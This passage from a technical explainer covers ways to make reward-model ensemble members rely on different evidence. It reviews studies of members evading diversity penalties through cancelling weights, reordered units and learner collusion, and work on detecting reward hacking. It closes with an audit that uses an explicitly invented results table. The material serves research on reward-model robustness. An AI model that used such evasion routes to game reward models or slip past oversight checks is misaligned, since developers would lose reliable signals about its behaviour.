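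$$\nabla W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

where the columns of $V$ are the forbidden directions. Each new network added three more directions to the list, for up to 50 rounds.

This worked on Shah and colleagues' images, which each combine a digit and a photograph. To find out which half a network used, Yunis swapped either the digits or the photographs between the two classes. Swapping the digits made the early networks wrong almost every time, and swapping the photographs had no effect. Networks from the later rounds had error rates above 60% when the photographs were swapped.

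In the middle rounds, the networks used finer and finer details of the digit. They started using the photograph only after the constraint had removed most of the digit's signal. A weaker version of the constraint, which treated each matrix as one long vector, never got the networks to use the photograph. Yunis suggests this is because orthogonality is too easy to satisfy in so many dimensions.

The method then failed on larger image networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten networks on photographs from ImageNet and tested how useful their combined features were for classifying a different set of photographs. Accuracy was 30.4% with the constraint and 29.8% without it, when the networks differed only by seed. The members' internal representations were also about as similar with the constraint as without it.

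Yunis suspects the networks had relearned the same features with their hidden units in a different order, which changes the weights but not the output. Yunis also describes the cancellation trick, in which many small negative entries make two vectors orthogonal while their large entries stay the same.

Reordering hidden units doesn't lower an overlap penalty on input gradients, because it leaves those gradients unchanged. The squared cosine between the original and reordered networks' gradients would still be 1. Cancellation among small entries can lower the penalty, just as it can lower the squared cosine between weights.

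### Different representations, similar predictions

Because of the reordering problem, Yunis next penalised similarity between the members' representations, using a measure called CKA. For a batch of examples, let $K_f$ be the table of dot products between every pair of examples' representations in network $f$, after centring. Then

$$\text{CKA}(f,g) = \frac{\langle K_f, K_g\rangle}{\lVert K_f\rVert\,\lVert K_g\rVert}$$

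This is the cosine between the two tables. It is high when both networks treat the same examples as similar, and reordering the hidden units does not change it.

The CKA penalty clearly helped on images but not on language. For the language test, Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple stories and measured their loss on Simple English Wikipedia. The table also includes methods that act on the members' predictions, with the best result for each.

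| Training | Images: accuracy on new task | Language: loss on new text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 29.8% | 7.68 |
| Forbidden weight directions | 30.4% | – |
| CKA penalty | 35.7% | 7.69 |
| Reward for different predictions | – | 7.66 |
| More weight on earlier members' errors | – | 7.65 |
| More weight where earlier members were uncertain | – | 7.65 |

The language results varied by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs, so none of the methods clearly beat training with different seeds. Four other versions of the CKA penalty also failed, including one that compared random projections of the representations to make evasion harder.

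To find the cause, Yunis also measured the similarity between the gradients of the prediction loss at the same layers. In the image networks, the CKA penalty reduced both similarities. In the language models, the representations became different but the gradients stayed similar, which suggests that the models were still doing much the same thing. Yunis attributes this to language modelling taking up most of a small model's capacity, which leaves little room for a second way to do the task.

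It is unclear which result is the better guide to reward models. Reward models process language, but they make a single judgement about each response, which is closer to classifying an image than to predicting every next word. Yunis's gradients also measured how the loss depends on internal representations, so similar values don't establish whether input gradients would be similar.

Ensemble members' representations may also differ least on the problems the members get wrong. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 91 pairs of language models and found that their representations differed most on problems they solved and least on hard problems they failed. Choosing ensemble members for their dissimilar representations would therefore do little to make their errors differ. A diversity penalty might change this pattern, but these models were trained without one.

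### Learner collusion

Ensemble members can also appear diverse by making opposite changes to their predictions. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, studied ensembles that trained only on the loss of their combined prediction. For $k$ members with predictions $f_i$, a mean of $\bar f$ and a correct value of $y$, the squared error of the mean is

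$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The last term measures diversity. Suppose the correct value is 5 and two members both predict 5. If one moves to 3 and the other to 7, their mean is still 5 and diversity rises from 0 to 4, but neither member has learned anything new. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

On four tabular datasets, ensemble members showed signs of inflating their measured diversity with constant shifts that cancelled in the combined prediction. Subtracting each member's shift typically removed about half of the measured diversity without changing the combined prediction. Leaving out some members at random greatly increased the error, because the remaining shifts no longer cancelled. On ImageNet, training on the combined loss lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for all eight architectures tested.

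A constant shift cannot satisfy an overlap penalty, because it has no gradient. The nearest equivalent in a reward model is the offset that depends on the prompt. Members' gradients can also cancel. Suppose both members reward length, but one rewards commas and the other penalises them. Their weights on standardised length and comma count are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. These are orthogonal, but their average is $(1,0)$, which rewards only length.

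These two members would disagree about real responses, unlike those in the 10,000-input example. But they would disagree only about commas, so a developer who studied their disagreements would not discover that both reward length.

LIT at least discourages this, because each member has its own prediction loss, which rises when irrelevant commas make its predictions worse. If a developer applied the loss only to the members' mean score, the effects of the commas would cancel and leave the loss unchanged. Jeffares and colleagues likewise found that collusion usually appeared only when training depended almost entirely on the combined loss.

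### Evasion without intent

Members can "collude" or "evade" the penalty without intending anything, because training changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the total loss. Small weights that cancel each other may lower the loss more easily than a new cue would. The networks in Teney and colleagues' 2022 collage experiment had a single hidden layer of eight units, yet they satisfied the penalty with isolated pixels.

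To deceive deliberately, a model would also have to represent its own training process and choose its behaviour to influence the outcome. None of these experiments tested for that, and their results can be explained without it. A developer who could rule out deception would therefore still have to check for evasion.

### Different reasons for using the same words

The penalty can also fail in the opposite way, by pushing apart members that already measure different things. Suppose a medical answer recommends a dose of $d$ milligrams when the correct dose is 400. One member scores accuracy as $-|d-400|$, and another scores safety as $-d$. Both scores depend on $d$, but the members rank 400 mg and 200 mg differently, so each provides information that the other does not.

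If the dose is the only input that affects either score, the squared cosine between the two scores' gradients is 1 wherever both gradients exist. Raising the dose lowers both scores at 600 mg, but at 200 mg it raises the accuracy score and lowers the safety score. LIT counts both cases as complete overlap. The penalty would push one member to rely less on the dose and more on something else, such as formatting. This would reduce the measured overlap, but the ensemble would lose one of its two useful checks on the dose.

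## How can evasion be prevented or detected?

The easiest evasion to prevent relies on directions in which real data never vary. A developer can prevent it by making the penalty count only realistic changes to the input. Teney and colleagues tried this on image classifiers in 2022, and it worked much better than the penalty alone. No one appears to have tried it on reward models, and text has no obvious equivalent of a realistic small change to an image. But researchers have edited responses and broken hidden states into features to measure what reward models respond to. Both methods could help detect ensemble members that use the same evidence.

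### Keeping gradients on the data manifold

The constraint starts from a collection of unlabelled inputs, ideally including the kinds of shifted data that the models will face. Teney and colleagues used these inputs to build a function $\text{proj}(x,v)$, which takes a direction $v$ at an input $x$ and keeps only the part along which real inputs vary. Training then adds a penalty for the distance between each model's input gradient and its projection:

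$$L_{\text{manifold}} = \lVert \text{proj}(x,\nabla f(x)) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2$$

The simplest projection uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. For the 256-pixel collages, 24 directions captured about 85% of the variance. PCA uses the same directions for every image, which is too simple for most real data.

The alternative is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (24 here) and reconstructs the image from them. To project a gradient, Teney and colleagues passed it through the network as if it were a small change to the image, and used the resulting change in the reconstruction as the projected gradient. An autoencoder learns to reproduce realistic variation, so it should lose most of an unrealistic change.

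The earlier example with 10,001 inputs shows why this helps. Two members had a weight of 1 on length and 10,000 small weights of 0.01 or −0.01 on inputs that never changed. The projection keeps the weight on length and removes the rest, so each member's distance is $10{,}000\times 0.01^2 = 1$. Shrinking the small weights to reduce this distance also removes the cancellation that made the gradients orthogonal.

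The constraint also handles inputs that are exact copies of each other. If two inputs $u$ and $v$ are always equal, real data vary only along the direction $(1,1)$. The gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are orthogonal, but their projections onto this direction are both $(1,1)$.

Ross and colleagues had earlier proposed a stricter version, which projects the gradients first and applies the squared cosine to the projections:

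$$\cos^2\big(J^\top\nabla f,\ J^\top\nabla g\big)$$

Here the columns of $J$ are the directions along the manifold at $x$. In both examples above, this measure is 1, its maximum. However, it ignores the part of each gradient that points off the manifold, so members can remain sensitive to unrealistic changes, which the soft penalty discourages. This difference could matter for a reward model, because an optimised policy may produce responses unlike any in the data.

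The hard projection worked in Ross's example of a curved surface, where the directions along the surface were known exactly. It failed in Teney and colleagues' early experiments with small neural networks, which were difficult to train under such a strict constraint, but it worked with linear classifiers.

### Results on images

With eight models, adding the soft constraint to the squared-cosine penalty raised the average across the four collage tests from 63.0% to 72.3% with PCA and 76.2% with the VAE. The constraint also favours smaller gradients, but this does not explain the gain, since penalising gradient size alone gave at most 63.8%.

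These results depended on unlabelled test images. Teney and colleagues learned the manifold from the training and test images together. In the training images, every digit 0 came with a pullover and a car, so only the test images showed that the tiles could vary separately. A developer who had only the training images might learn a manifold that excluded images in which only one tile had changed.

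The second test was telling tumours from normal tissue in Camelyon17, the set of images from different hospitals. The independence penalty alone had raised the accuracy of the best of 12 linear classifiers on a frozen network from 68.4% to 74.6% on images from new hospitals. The table shows the best classifier's accuracy when Teney and colleagues added the manifold constraint.

| Form of the constraint | PCA | VAE |
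|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Hard projection | 81.6% | 76.3% |

The results varied by up to 2.9 points between seeds, so they do not show that the hard projection is better. The 81.6% figure also comes from the frozen network with the largest gain of the ten tested. Across all ten, the hard projection with PCA improved accuracy by 6.0 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the independence penalty alone.

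All these figures use oracle selection, but choosing a good classifier might not take many labels. In a few runs, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000. The classifiers' accuracy on that sample correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the test set.

The gains were smaller on GQA, the set of questions about photographs. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the best model scored 67.9% with ordinary training, 67.6% with the independence penalty, and 68.7% with both the penalty and the constraint. On questions with unusual answers, the scores were 66.5%, 67.1% and 72.5%. But the advantage on unusual answers disappeared when the test included every type of question. The best ordinary model scored 35.6% on them, while the constrained models reached 35.2% in one set-up and 33.8% in another.

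The constraint also does little about cues that are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Both can vary separately, so a two-dimensional manifold includes both directions, and members with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have no overlap. A developer could instead weight each direction by how much the data vary in it:

$$\frac{\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla g}{\sqrt{\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f}\ \sqrt{\nabla g^\top\Sigma\,\nabla g}}$$

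where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. For these two members the result is 0.9. For linear members in general, it equals the correlation between their scores on real data, so a penalty on it would also push apart members that agree because both measure quality.

### Is there a data manifold for text?

Token embeddings do not seem to form a manifold that a developer could learn. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On a smooth surface of dimension $d$, this number should grow roughly as the distance to the power $d$. In all four language models tested, the growth around many tokens broke this pattern, and the estimated dimension varied from token to token. Keeping a fixed number of PCA directions would therefore suit some tokens better than others. Even if a smooth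 surface were fitted through the embeddings, most points on it would not correspond to any token.

The Camelyon17 method would be easier to apply to members that are linear heads on a frozen backbone. A developer could compute the difference between the hidden states of two responses to the same prompt, for many prompts, and run PCA on these differences. Projecting the heads' weights onto the top principal components would remove sensitivity to anything that never differs between two responses, such as the prompt's topic. The method would still miss evasion in which two heads use different directions that both carry information about length but are not perfectly correlated.

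### Edits in place of gradients

For text, a realistic edit can serve the same purpose as a direction along the manifold does for images. The developer measures how much a member's score changes when a rewrite changes one property of a response, rather than computing a gradient. If one member counts tokens at odd positions and another counts tokens at even positions, their gradients don't overlap, but both would give a longer version a higher score, so the edit would show that both rely on length.

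Changing only one property of a response is difficult. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to rewrite each response twice, first to change the property and then to change it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that side effects common to both cancel.

One test measured whether the first letter of a film review affected a reward model's score, using data in which typos had been added only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly indicates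 that the first letter has no effect.

This method gave much smaller estimates of length's effect on several leading reward models than comparing the average scores of long and short responses did. The same concern applies to the length test by Fein and colleagues, which compared rewritten long answers with original short ones. Other changes made in rewriting could account for some of the difference they found.

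Double rewriting cancels side effects only if they are the same whichever way the rewrite changes the property, and if their effect on the score is additive with the property's own effect. Lengthening a response may break the first condition if it tends to add information that shortening does not remove.

A developer could measure overlap by editing many responses and correlating the resulting changes in two members' scores. This correlation could also serve as a training penalty, and it would not need second derivatives because it uses only ordinary scores. But members should respond alike when an edit corrects a mistake, so the penalty should cover only edits that change suspected spurious cues. This method would also miss any shared cue that no one thought to edit, and it could not separate two properties that the model writing the edits always changes together.

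Human judgements are needed to tell whether a response shared by several reward models is a fault. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per property. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, because people often preferred the lists too.

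### Comparing interpretable features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for shared evidence without choosing the cues in advance. A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary, and people can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Since a reward head is linear, the score also splits into one contribution per feature:

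$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c, \qquad \omega_i = w^\top d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction in the hidden state, and $w$ is the reward head. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used this formula on a reward function that they had reconstructed from a policy's behaviour. They flagged features whose contributions were unusually high on known examples of reward hacking, and used them to detect hacked responses with more than 90% precision. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model itself.

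These features can causally affect scores. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model that scores each step of a mathematical solution. They found features that were more active on wrong steps with high scores than on normal steps. Correcting for these features reduced reward hacking, while intervening on random features had little effect.

If the ensemble members are heads on a shared backbone, a developer could train one feature dictionary and compare how much each feature contributes to each member's reward. Even zero overlap would not prove that the members use different evidence, because one might rely on a feature for long paragraphs and another on a feature for long lists, and both would then reward length. Checking whether the contributions are correlated across responses would catch some of these cases.

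The result could also depend on the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries that differed only in their random seed shared 30% of their features in one test on Llama 3 8B. Members with separate backbones would need separate dictionaries, so their features could differ even if the members used the same evidence. The comparison would also omit any part of the score that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

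### Penalising shared information

DICE penalises redundancy directly. Rame and Cord (2021), in *DICE*, wanted ensemble members to make the same predictions for different reasons. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are two members' internal representations and $Y$ is the correct label, DICE penalises the conditional mutual information

$$I(Z_1;Z_2\mid Y)$$

This measures how much information one representation provides about the other when the label $Y$ is already known. Without conditioning on $Y$, the penalty would also discourage the members from both predicting the label.

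To estimate this quantity, Rame and Cord train another network, called a discriminator, on pairs of representations. Half of the pairs are two members' representations of the same image, and half are their representations of different images of the same class. If the discriminator can distinguish the two kinds of pair, the members share something beyond the class, such as a detail of the background. Rame and Cord then train the members to make the discriminator fail. A further term removes information about the image that does not help predict the label.

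DICE would detect the members that compute $2u$ and $2v$ from equal inputs $u$ and $v$, because each representation determines the other even though their gradients do not overlap. An ideal discriminator would still detect this dependence after the hidden units were reordered or otherwise reversibly changed, although a real one might miss it.

DICE's measured gains are modest. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised the score of a four-member ensemble with shared early layers from 76.8% under ordinary training to 77.5%. A similar method that did not condition on the label scored 77.3%. These tests used image classifiers and ordinary test data, so they do not show whether DICE separates spurious cues from better evidence.

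Conditioning on the label would cause two problems for reward models. Suppose that two members each record only which response in a pair is longer. If the longer response wins 70% of the time whichever position it is in, the members' conditional mutual information is 0.61 nats, and DICE would penalise them. If the longer response always wins, the label determines which one is longer, so the conditional mutual information is zero and DICE would miss the shared cue. DICE would also penalise two members that both measure quality, because a preference label does not record how much better one response is, and annotators sometimes choose the worse one.

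### An audit for a trained ensemble

Each of these methods has blind spots, so a developer would need several tests to check a reward model ensemble. The following audit combines them, though no one appears to have published a test of the whole procedure. It compares the ensemble with a baseline of the same size that uses the same pretrained model and preference data, but whose members were trained independently without the penalty.

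The developer changes one suspected cue at a time, rewriting held-out responses twice for each, and records how much each member's score changes. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of that member's score gaps makes the changes comparable across members. One set of edits should correct factual errors, to check that the members still respond to quality.

The edits should cover many cues. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues, so correcting one can shift optimisation toward the others. It also describes earlier work in which two corrections for length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted a longer response. An ensemble member that ignores length completely is therefore not always better.

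**Developers can test each member on only the evidence that another uses.** For heads on a shared backbone, they can adapt the mixture test that Morwani and colleagues used on images. The adapted test combines the hidden states of two responses. The part that member A uses comes from one response, and the rest comes from the other. If member B ranks these mixtures in the same order as the responses that supplied A's part, B can use A's evidence.

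This test would miss the members that count odd and even positions, because A's tokens would contain nothing for B to count. A stronger version trains a small model to predict B's score gap from A's evidence alone. Some success is expected, since both members should track quality. The developer should therefore run the test on pairs with a similar difference in quality and compare the result with that of the baseline ensemble.

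**Evasion can be detected by testing the ensemble on pairs in which the cue and quality conflict.** The earlier planted-cue experiment would supply such pairs, as would questions with checkable answers. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can judge a question should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. A hedged correct answer and a direct wrong answer make a good conflict pair because the worse answer sounds more confident. The most useful measure is the share of pairs that every member gets wrong, because when all members prefer the worse answer, neither the mean nor the minimum of their scores can rank the better one first.

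The numbers in the next table are invented. They show how an audit for length might turn out for ensembles of five.

| Measure | Independent members | Penalised, pass | Penalised, fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared cosine of score-gap gradients | 0.0025 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Members that reward added length without new information | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Members that reward the correction of an error | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
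| Variance in one member's score gaps predictable from another's evidence, at similar quality | 60% | 20% | 57% |
| Average member's accuracy on ordinary pairs | 72% | 70% | 71% |
| Average member's accuracy on conflict pairs | 40% | 62% | 41% |
| Conflict pairs that every member gets wrong | 45% | 8% | 43% |

Both penalised ensembles have the same low gradient overlap, so overlap cannot be used to distinguish them. In the failing ensemble, every member still rewards length, and the members are wrong together almost as often as independent members are. With 400 conflict pairs, a share near 45% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the fall to 43% in this ensemble could easily be chance, while the fall to 8% in the other is too large to be plausibly chance.

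An ensemble that passes a test for reliance on length could still rely on a cue that no one has tested. Trying to predict one member's scores from another's evidence does not require a list of cues, so it could help detect an unknown cue, though it would not show what the cue is.

If the audit identifies a shared cue, the developer can train against it directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the exaggerated property was labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their performance on the RewardBench benchmark stayed about the same.
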